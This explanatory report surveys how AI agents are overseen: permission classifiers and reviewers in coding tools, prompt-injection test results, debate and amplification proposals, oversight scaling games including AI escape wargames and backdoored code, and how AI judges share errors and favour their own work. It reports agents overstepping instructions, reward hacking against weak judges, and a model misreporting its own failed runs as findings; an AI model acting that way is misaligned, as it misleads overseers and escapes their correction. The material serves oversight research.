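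For some commands, neither a person nor a classifier can judge the danger from the text. A standard command to clear out temporary files may delete only those files in one project but delete the source code in another, depending on a script it runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a tool did damage that neither its name nor the command revealed. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the tasks with no approval step and in 62.7% with auto mode, although this auto mode setup used an OpenAI model as the classifier instead of Anthropic's.

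Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives a model a short report of what changed. Harm fell to 6.9%. In a separate comparison, a model that read the whole conversation blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the same tasks without the report and 1.0% with it. Like the classifier, a person reading an ordinary permission prompt doesn't see what the command would change, so in these cases the evidence a reviewer sees probably matters more than whether the reviewer is human.

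### Plans and single permissions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. The figure is weak evidence for that, because nearly all requests are harmless. The experiment is much better evidence, because everyone in it saw a command they should have rejected.

When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, however, users reject 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may want a different design or have remembered a requirement. But the difference shows that the same users do push back when asked about what they want, which they know better than the agent does. They often have no such advantage in judging whether a particular shell command is safe, a technical question they face dozens of times a day.

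*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a survey of 203 developers. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. Respondents did step in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers, but they match the pattern in Anthropic's figures.

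### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex relies more on restricting what the agent can do than on reviewing its actions. By default the agent works in a sandbox, where it can edit project files and run local commands but can't use the network. Only requests to go beyond those limits need approval. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends these requests to a second agent instead of the user.

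Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the effect in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person. Auto-review approved 713 and rejected 7. After four of the rejections the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user, so a person had to make 3 decisions instead of 720.

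OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier does. According to its documentation, *Auto-review*, it usually receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool outputs, and it can look up missing facts itself. This should help it find out whose job an agent is about to cancel, but it also exposes the reviewer to the agent's account of its own work. When Anthropic tried adding such material, its classifier did worse on the actions that went beyond users' instructions. The two companies used different models and tests, so it isn't clear which design is better.

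Auto-review interrupts the agent after three rejections in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one more attempt at a rejected action, but this approval isn't always final. The request goes back through the reviewer, which can reject it again if the company's policy doesn't let users override that kind of rejection.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with human approvers. In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review rejected 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped, close to the classifier's 89% in the August study, though the cases were different. It approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks requests users would approve, but it is poor evidence of safety when users approve almost everything. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security or protect against a model that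 deliberately hides its intentions.

In July, the firm Trajectory Labs tested both products for Anthropic by planting instructions in material the agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access and no reviewer, so Auto-review cut the success rate by more than two thirds. Auto mode's effect is harder to judge, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models even with the checks off. The programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation.

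### Whether a person improves on the machine

Outside coding, researchers have long asked whether a person and a machine together do better than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, measuring differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. On average, combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

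The outcome depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

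Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine, while people who are worse at it overrule the machine when they shouldn't. In more than 95% of the systems they examined, the person made the final decision. By contrast, the calculation for the August study let either the person or the classifier block a command, so adding a person could not lower the catch rate, though it could add false alarms and reading time. If the testers had made the final decision and ignored the classifier, the catch rate would have been 13.6%.

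There was some reason to think this pattern was fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain when restricted to studies from 2022–23. But the pattern reappears in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI (the kind that writes text or makes images) and draws on 420 almost entirely different papers. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few studies tested the AI by itself. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for this analysis, with only small human checks. Results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though the analysis can't show that dividing the work was the cause.

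In some cases, a person with final approval can still improve the result. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made the final stock decisions after seeing a language model's recommendation did about 10% better than the better of the human-only and AI-only arrangements, though the experiment used only three inventory problems.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that fact-checking was most accurate when people judged only the sentences where an AI was least confident and the AI judged the rest. The Google DeepMind study had an AI system and human raters check 1,918 sentences for factual accuracy. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the raters' majority vote 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters' answers for just those sentences raised overall accuracy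 to 89.3%, and showing the raters search results and evidence raised it to 91.3%. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much. The gains may be slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off for low confidence using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this approach on 3,957 items that resemble real oversight work, such as recognising deception or unsafe actions by agents. Groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of items and the AI on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the raters were right and the AI was wrong, so a perfect method of choosing between the two answers would have reached 78.0%. Even the best method tested for each setup scored, on average, 0.3 points below the raters or the AI alone, whichever was better, because the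 confidence scores did not identify the AI's mistakes well enough.

AI assistance also made the raters less useful as a separate check. Without it, they were right on 36.7% of the items that the AI got wrong, and with one form of assistance this fell to 20.6%. Unaided raters recognised the danger in detailed but unsafe agent plans 89.7% of the time, about as often as the classifier blocked dangerous commands in the August study. The raters were judging plans rather than commands, and judging them was their whole job, but the result suggests that the 13.6% reflects the conditions of clicking through permission prompts more than a general inability to recognise danger.

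Auto mode does not send people the cases where they are most likely to help. It returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, when the classifier has already found a problem. The 116 commands the classifier allowed in the August study would have run without anyone seeing them. Asking the user whenever the classifier detects a danger but is uncertain about consent might catch some of the misses that Anthropic described in March. This would work only if the classifier is uncertain in those cases, and Shi and colleagues found that a model's confidence is often a poor guide to its errors.

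## How AI systems are used to oversee stronger AI systems

Auto mode's classifier judges shell commands, which a competent programmer could also judge with enough time and the right information. Developers also want AI overseers for work that people could not judge reliably however long they spent on it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. Years of growth figures might show whether an economic policy was good, but waiting for them is far too slow for training a model.

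Human grading is slow. Training on human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of comparisons between answers, and developers have to collect new ones if they change their minds about what they want. Adding more graders, human or artificial, can solve that problem, but it doesn't help when the output contains a flaw that none of them can recognise.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker judge supervise a system that outperforms it. Most of the main proposals date from 2018 to 2022, and they differ mainly in which tasks they leave to people.

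### AI feedback guided by written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm. The method works as follows:

1. A model that has learned only to be helpful receives a request meant to draw out a harmful answer, such as how to break into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The model criticises its own answer in the light of a principle picked at random from a short list, and rewrites the answer. It can repeat this several times with different principles.
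3. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
4. The retrained model writes pairs of answers to similar requests, and a model chooses whichever fits a given principle better.
5. Further training uses these choices about harm, along with human choices about helpfulness, in the same way as ordinary human feedback.

People wrote the principles, of which there were about ten, supplied a few worked examples and judged helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that Anthropic had trained on human labels for harm. Anyone can read and debate ten principles, unlike tens of thousands of private labels. But people no longer review the individual judgements of harm, and Bai and colleagues warned that automating supervision could obscure how a system reaches its decisions. They also acknowledged that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

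AI feedback is now common in model training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that training on tasks that software can't easily check, such as creative writing and experimental design, relies heavily on ratings from human experts, language models or both.

Using an AI judge solves the problem of speed, but it isn't clear that it solves the problem of flaws nobody can see. In 2022 the AI judged harmfulness, which crowdworkers could judge too. An AI judge weaker than the model in training has the same difficulty as a weak human judge, and the model can learn to exploit its mistakes.

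### Critiques for human graders

A model can also write a critique and leave the grading to a person. Elasky and colleagues summarise two earlier studies of this approach, by Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and McAleese and colleagues in 2024. The critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code that models had written, though the critic models sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics, but that their own outputs were harder to criticise. A critic therefore has to improve along with the models it reviews to remain as useful.

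In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. Litvak had created all seven of the errors that every system missed by deleting information from a paper. It is easier to criticise a wrong number than to notice that a paper never mentions how many participants dropped out. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the results don't show how many a human editor would have to sort through.

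The person also has to notice when the AI is wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) tested this with an AI judge that rates teaching videos. Experts who were explicitly checking for errors identified 44% of those that researchers had planted in the judge's output, and wrongly objected to 10% of its correct judgements. They revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). Testers in the August study of auto mode caught a smaller share of problems, blocking 13.6% of dangerous commands.

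### Recursive reward modelling and amplification

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). A person first trains a simple assistant by rating its work. That assistant then helps the person rate a more capable one, which helps with the next, and so on. For example, assistants can help a person train a model to write fantasy novels by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. Without this help, the person would have to read every novel. Each of the assistants' tasks is easier than writing a novel, and the person can learn to trust the assistants one at a time.

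The person still gives the final rating but does a smaller share of the evaluation at each stage. Somebody also has to check that the assistants cover every aspect of the work. If none of them checks whether the plot is copied from another book, training may reward copying. Leike and colleagues suggest having another agent look for such gaps.

Iterated amplification, from Christiano and colleagues, divides a hard question into easier ones. For example, a person who wants to know the largest risks in a hundred-page design document asks copies of a model about parts of it and combines their answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. The person and the improved copies can answer slightly harder questions together, and developers use those answers for the next round of training. At every stage, the person and copies together should be a little better than the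 model alone.

The person chooses the subquestions and decides what the answers together imply. A second model learns to imitate even these decisions, which saves time. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the team also inspects the model during training.

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five small computing problems, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network. It worked almost as well as training on the correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, rather than tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written program split the problems, not a person. The experiment therefore shows that the training is stable, but not that people can split up an economic policy or a security plan in the same way.

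A simpler version of the same ladder leaves people out of most of the steps. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, consider it natural for developers to use the previous generation of a model as the judge when they train the next one. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two models argue in front of a human judge. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. Training rewards each model only for winning.

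Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, rather than compare every possible destination. Debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say researchers have to test in each setting.

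The mathematical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a program limited to polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

- Alone, the judge can answer the questions in the class P, which are those that such a program can solve.
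- With one model supplying evidence, the judge can settle questions in NP, where a correct answer may be hard to find but is quick to check.
- With two models debating over a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to give a count for each half, and says there are four up to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, which is false. Bob disputes the count for the upper half. Alice then says that there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the count for the last four numbers. She says there is one in 13–14 and one in 15–16, and Bob disputes the count for the last pair. Alice must now claim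 that 15 or 16 is prime, which the judge can check quickly. Four rounds were enough for 16 numbers, and 30 would be enough for a billion.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with a million elementary steps, the judge reads at most about 23 bits, each a yes or no.

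These results assume that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never misjudges a simple point. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies. The original theory also assumed that the honest debater had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops this assumption, but its version requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting why every part works.

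Short debates have another weakness, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so difficult that nobody can tell which one is false. The honest debater may know that the argument contains an error but be unable to locate it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate to discourage arguments with hidden errors. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither debater can find a flaw in the probabilities, Bob wins, so Alice gains nothing by hiding an error where neither of them can find it.

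Under certain assumptions, an honest prover can always win, and an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a similar amount of computing. An earlier preprint contained a mistaken definition that undermined its main theorem. Three people who later became co-authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

The main restriction is that a correct argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't greatly change the conclusion. Suppose a program works only if all 100 of its parts work, and the parts fail independently. If each part is 99.9% likely to work, the program is about 90% likely to work. At 98% each, that falls to 13%. Bob could defeat this argument by being slightly pessimistic about every part, even if the program is fine. Alice would do better with overlapping tests, so that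 her case doesn't depend on any one of them. The method is designed not to accept incorrect work, though it can reject correct work if the argument for it is unstable.

In all these versions, a person judges one narrow point at the end. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it judge most debates, so people may not often judge even that point.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

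Early experiments on debate had mixed results. Debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and much less when the judge had the same information as they did.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people in a harder setting. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on scientific and technological topics that few of them would know well. Participants chose between two statements, saw the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argue for one or both, and chose again. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Several AI models also judged debates, and the table shows their results when no beliefs had been planted in them.

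| Judge | What the judge saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser, arguing for either answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The people improved after a debate but not after hearing a single adviser. This is encouraging because much of today's oversight is like the single-adviser setup, in which a model presents its own work and a person decides whether to accept it. But 57.6% accuracy is not much better than chance. A confidence-weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%. Individual judgements with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of judgements were that confident.

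The AI judges differed widely. GPT-5.2 improved and Gemma-3-4B got worse, both by statistically significant amounts, while Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges did no better than smaller ones. A developer can't assume that a debate format that helps human judges will also help the model that replaces them.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. In their experiments on programming and logic puzzles, one model proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. Criticism helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and when the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five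 combinations. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the first critique, which suggests that a single good critic might provide most of debate's benefit.

A critic also seems to help during training. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. When the judge worked alone, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as its reward kept rising. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7%, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers produced 77.3% accuracy.

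The longer plateau matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. In early trials, however, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. The experiment had no human judges, so it isn't known whether people would be easier or harder for a trained critic to mislead.

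*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that models cooperate, instead of competing, to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can check.

### The argument by induction

Recursive oversight means using AI systems to oversee other AI systems in a chain, so that each link vouches for the next. Leike and colleagues compare the case for it to a proof by induction, the method mathematicians use to show that something is true of every whole number:

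1. **Starting point.** People can check the first AI overseer well enough to trust it.
2. **Step.** If an overseer is trustworthy, it can establish whether a slightly stronger system is trustworthy too, perhaps with human help.
3. **Conclusion.** Every system in the chain is trustworthy, including those that people could never have checked themselves.

The appeal of a chain in which each AI system oversees a stronger one is that no person has to judge the strongest system directly. But a trustworthy overseer needs both the ability to recognise bad work and the right aims, and either could be lost along the chain. Researchers can study a single step through weak-to-strong supervision, in which they train a stronger model on a weaker model's labels.

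Each step in the chain succeeds only with some probability, unlike a step in a mathematical proof, which is certain, so a longer chain is more likely to fail. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For the chain to reach 95%, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

The steps may well not be independent. The chain would succeed 95% of the time if all the failures happened together, but only 50% of the time if no two did. Overseers that tend to miss the same errors are closer to the first case, so their chain would fail less often, but when it failed no later overseer would detect it. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes would grow from one stage to the next or whether developers could design the process to correct them, for example by training agents to look for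 each other's errors.

### How the odds change as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate these probabilities. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and use Elo ratings, which predict the results of chess games from the difference between two players' ratings. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the other system's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

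1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it about 9%.

Each model has a general rating, taken from a public ranking of chatbots, and a separate rating for each role in each game. Engels and colleagues expect a model's game rating to stay flat while the model is too weak to play, then rise with its general rating, and level off once it plays as well as possible. They fitted lines to the results of four games and calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system whose general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

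| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player in a group is secretly an opponent | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Recognise a program with a deliberately hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% rate is close to no oversight, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time, even though it appears much better than the rest. The rates fall further as the gap grows.

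These estimates already assume the best number of steps, which is not always the largest. Suppose that general ability translates point for point into skill at the game, and that the game favours overseers by 400 points when both sides are equally capable. Overseeing a system 400 points stronger in a single step then has a 50% chance of success. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each overseer has a 200-point advantage and wins about 76% of the time, so both steps succeed about 58% of the time. With three steps, the chance falls slightly to 56%, because there are more opportunities to fail.

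If the game favours neither side, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step and less than 6% with two. Engels and colleagues also found that, in general, the best number of steps increases with the gap in ability when the game favours the overseer, and that one step is best when it doesn't. Before adding steps, a developer therefore needs to know whether overseeing is easier than evading oversight when both sides are equally able.

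The percentages are rough. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains by assuming that steps are independent. They prompted the systems to play their roles, and the models are now old. The work is more useful for showing what a developer would have to measure than for predicting how often real oversight would fail.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

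All of these proposals rely on work being easier to check than to produce. Leike and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and support it with the widespread belief among computer scientists that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find.

A proof from November 2026 is probably the best example so far. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as a proof assistant that reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work repeatedly by hand. At ten seconds a line, one person working full-time would need more than 23 years to read the proof.

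The Lean community certified the proof the next day and described the process in a blog post, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then checked the steps. Two of these checkers have been mathematically proven never to accept a false proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files also found no errors.

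People therefore had to understand a short statement and enough about the checkers to trust them. The capability and honesty of the system that wrote the proof did not matter. This check provides much stronger assurance than a verdict from an AI overseer, which might make the same mistakes as that system or be misled by a persuasive argument.

However, people can check a proof without understanding it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the checks show that the theorem is true but not why. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the 22 November draft still depends on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

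Proofs in ordinary mathematical writing are harder to certify than Lean proofs. Torres also describes a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person, that appeared online on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems with it. A critic can show that a proof is wrong by finding a single error, but finding none doesn't show that the proof is right. Of these two proofs, only the Lean one came with a method for showing that it was right.

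Most AI work has no such checker, because it has no exact definition of a correct result and no exact rules for reaching one. Whether a research report is sound depends on facts about the world and on what the report leaves out. Debate can't supply missing facts either. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin.

Software is somewhere in between. Tests can check particular cases, and a formal proof can show that a program always meets its specification, but someone still has to write the right specification. At the online shop, the code could be proven to block any second payment within a minute and still stop a customer who wants to buy a second gift card.

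## How AI overseers fail

Where no exact checker exists, a developer who wants to automate oversight has to rely on an AI overseer's judgement. This creates four problems, which need different remedies. Several overseers can miss the same errors. An overseer can favour certain kinds of work, including its own. Training can teach a model to produce what its overseer rewards rather than what the developer wants. And somebody still has to check the overseer.

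### Correlated errors

A second reviewer helps only by catching what the first one missed. If two reviewers each miss a share *p* of bad actions, and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the chance that both miss a given bad action is

P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

A correlation of 0 means that the misses are independent, and 1 means that both reviewers miss exactly the same actions. The table shows the results when each reviewer misses 10%. The last column applies them to the online shop, where about one request a week is bad.

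| Correlation | Both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches | A bad request gets through every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 100 weeks |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% | 27 weeks |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10 weeks |

A second reviewer is still worth having when the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.3. But an organization that assumed the errors were independent would expect a bad request to get through about once every two years, when the actual rate would be about once every six months.

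Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar the mistakes of different language models are. The raw rate of agreement is misleading, because two accurate models agree often just by both being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. An older measure, error consistency, therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

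(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models actually matched on 91% of questions, the result would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. For two equally accurate reviewers, this equals *r* in the first formula. CAPA, the measure that Goel and colleagues use, changes this calculation by treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for the probability each model gives to each possible answer.

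Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend is worrying for oversight because people will depend on AI overseers most when models are too capable for people to catch their errors. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

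Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. This agreement was substantially higher among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. Some of it may be harmless, since some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and better models may choose those.

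### Whether models from different developers help

Using reviewers from different developers should help, since Kim found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but much of the correlation remains. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli estimates that a panel of nine leading models provides only as much information as about 2.2 independent votes. The shortfall was stable across tasks and prompts, and no way of weighting the votes could make up for it.

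A standard formula puts the effective number of votes from *n* judges at *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the correlation between each pair of judges. By that formula, 2.2 votes from nine judges implies a correlation of about 0.39, and a thousand such judges would count as only 2.6 votes. A developer gains almost nothing by adding more judges of the same kind after the first few.

Changing the kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge, at scoring work against written criteria. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the reference labels, and the language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. More expensive versions of the models had the same problem. The cause isn't clear, but the judges may have learned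 similar habits in training or applied the criteria too literally. The criteria may also have left out conventions that the human raters took for granted, in which case better instructions would help more than another judge.

A developer can't find an error that all its overseers share by looking for cases where they disagree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a result by Afrin and Shihab that averaging doesn't remove an error common to all the evaluators, and their scores don't reveal it. Developers can also look for contradictions, for example by asking a judge the same question in different words. This catches inconsistent judges but misses shared errors that are consistent.

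Diversity still helps. At a correlation of 0.39, a second reviewer cuts the share of missed actions from 10% to about 4.5%. Goel and colleagues also found evidence that diversity helps in weak-to-strong supervision, where a stronger model is trained on a weaker model's labels. Across 12 pairs of small models and 15 tasks, this training raised the stronger model's average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, and the gains were larger where the two models' mistakes differed more. The study did not show that the difference caused the gains, which would require making a model less similar without also making it less capable.

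These estimates of correlation come from exam questions and grading tasks, and the correlation could be higher or lower for dangerous actions by agents. A team that wants a useful second reviewer might gain more from giving it different evidence, such as a report of what a command changed in an isolated copy of the project, than from choosing a model from a different developer. Human reviewers aren't automatically independent either, since the testers in Anthropic's August study did worst on the commands that the classifier missed.

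### Bias in the judge

A biased judge consistently favours some kinds of work regardless of quality, so training a model on the judge's scores pushes the model towards those kinds of work. A single judge can be biased, whereas correlated errors involve at least two reviewers.

Language models tend to prefer their own output. Goel and colleagues showed that this preference extends to other models that make similar mistakes. They had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, wrongly ranked a smaller Qwen model above Llama-3.1-70B. It marked 71% of the smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of the Llama model's, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

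All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. The adjusted correlations between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. In the Qwen and Llama families, the larger judges had lower correlations, which might suggest that the problem will fade as models improve. But Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own work, and could make it worse. Both findings may be right, since the first study measured preference for similar models and the second measured preference for a model's own work.

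Models also prefer their own output in professional work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives models tasks from its staff's work and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met those standards and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with this preference will stop revising too early, and a reviewer built on the same model may agree that the work is finished.

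Models can also misjudge their own work without favouring it over anyone else's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who read only the write-up could easily accept this claim, because the numbers were real and only the explanation was wrong.

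The best remedy for bias in an AI judge is to compare its ratings with people's and correct it. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. Giving the judges relevant literature or telling them to act as scientists helped only slightly. But a fairly small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than leading models, and agreed with the scientists about as closely as human peer reviewers agree with each other.

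However, this remedy copies people's biases along with their judgement. The scientists in the survey gave higher ratings to ideas that resembled their own, a fault much like the one Goel and colleagues found in AI judges. A model trained on such ratings would presumably learn the same bias.

Even so, a judge's bias toward its own answers is easier to measure than shared misses, because the bias affects many cases. Suppose people identify 200 pairs of equally good answers, each with one answer by the judge and one by somebody else. An unbiased judge would pick its own answer about 50% of the time. If it does so 70% of the time, the margin of error is only about 6 percentage points, so the developer can be confident that the bias is real. This method works only where people can tell which answers are equally good.

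### Training against the grader

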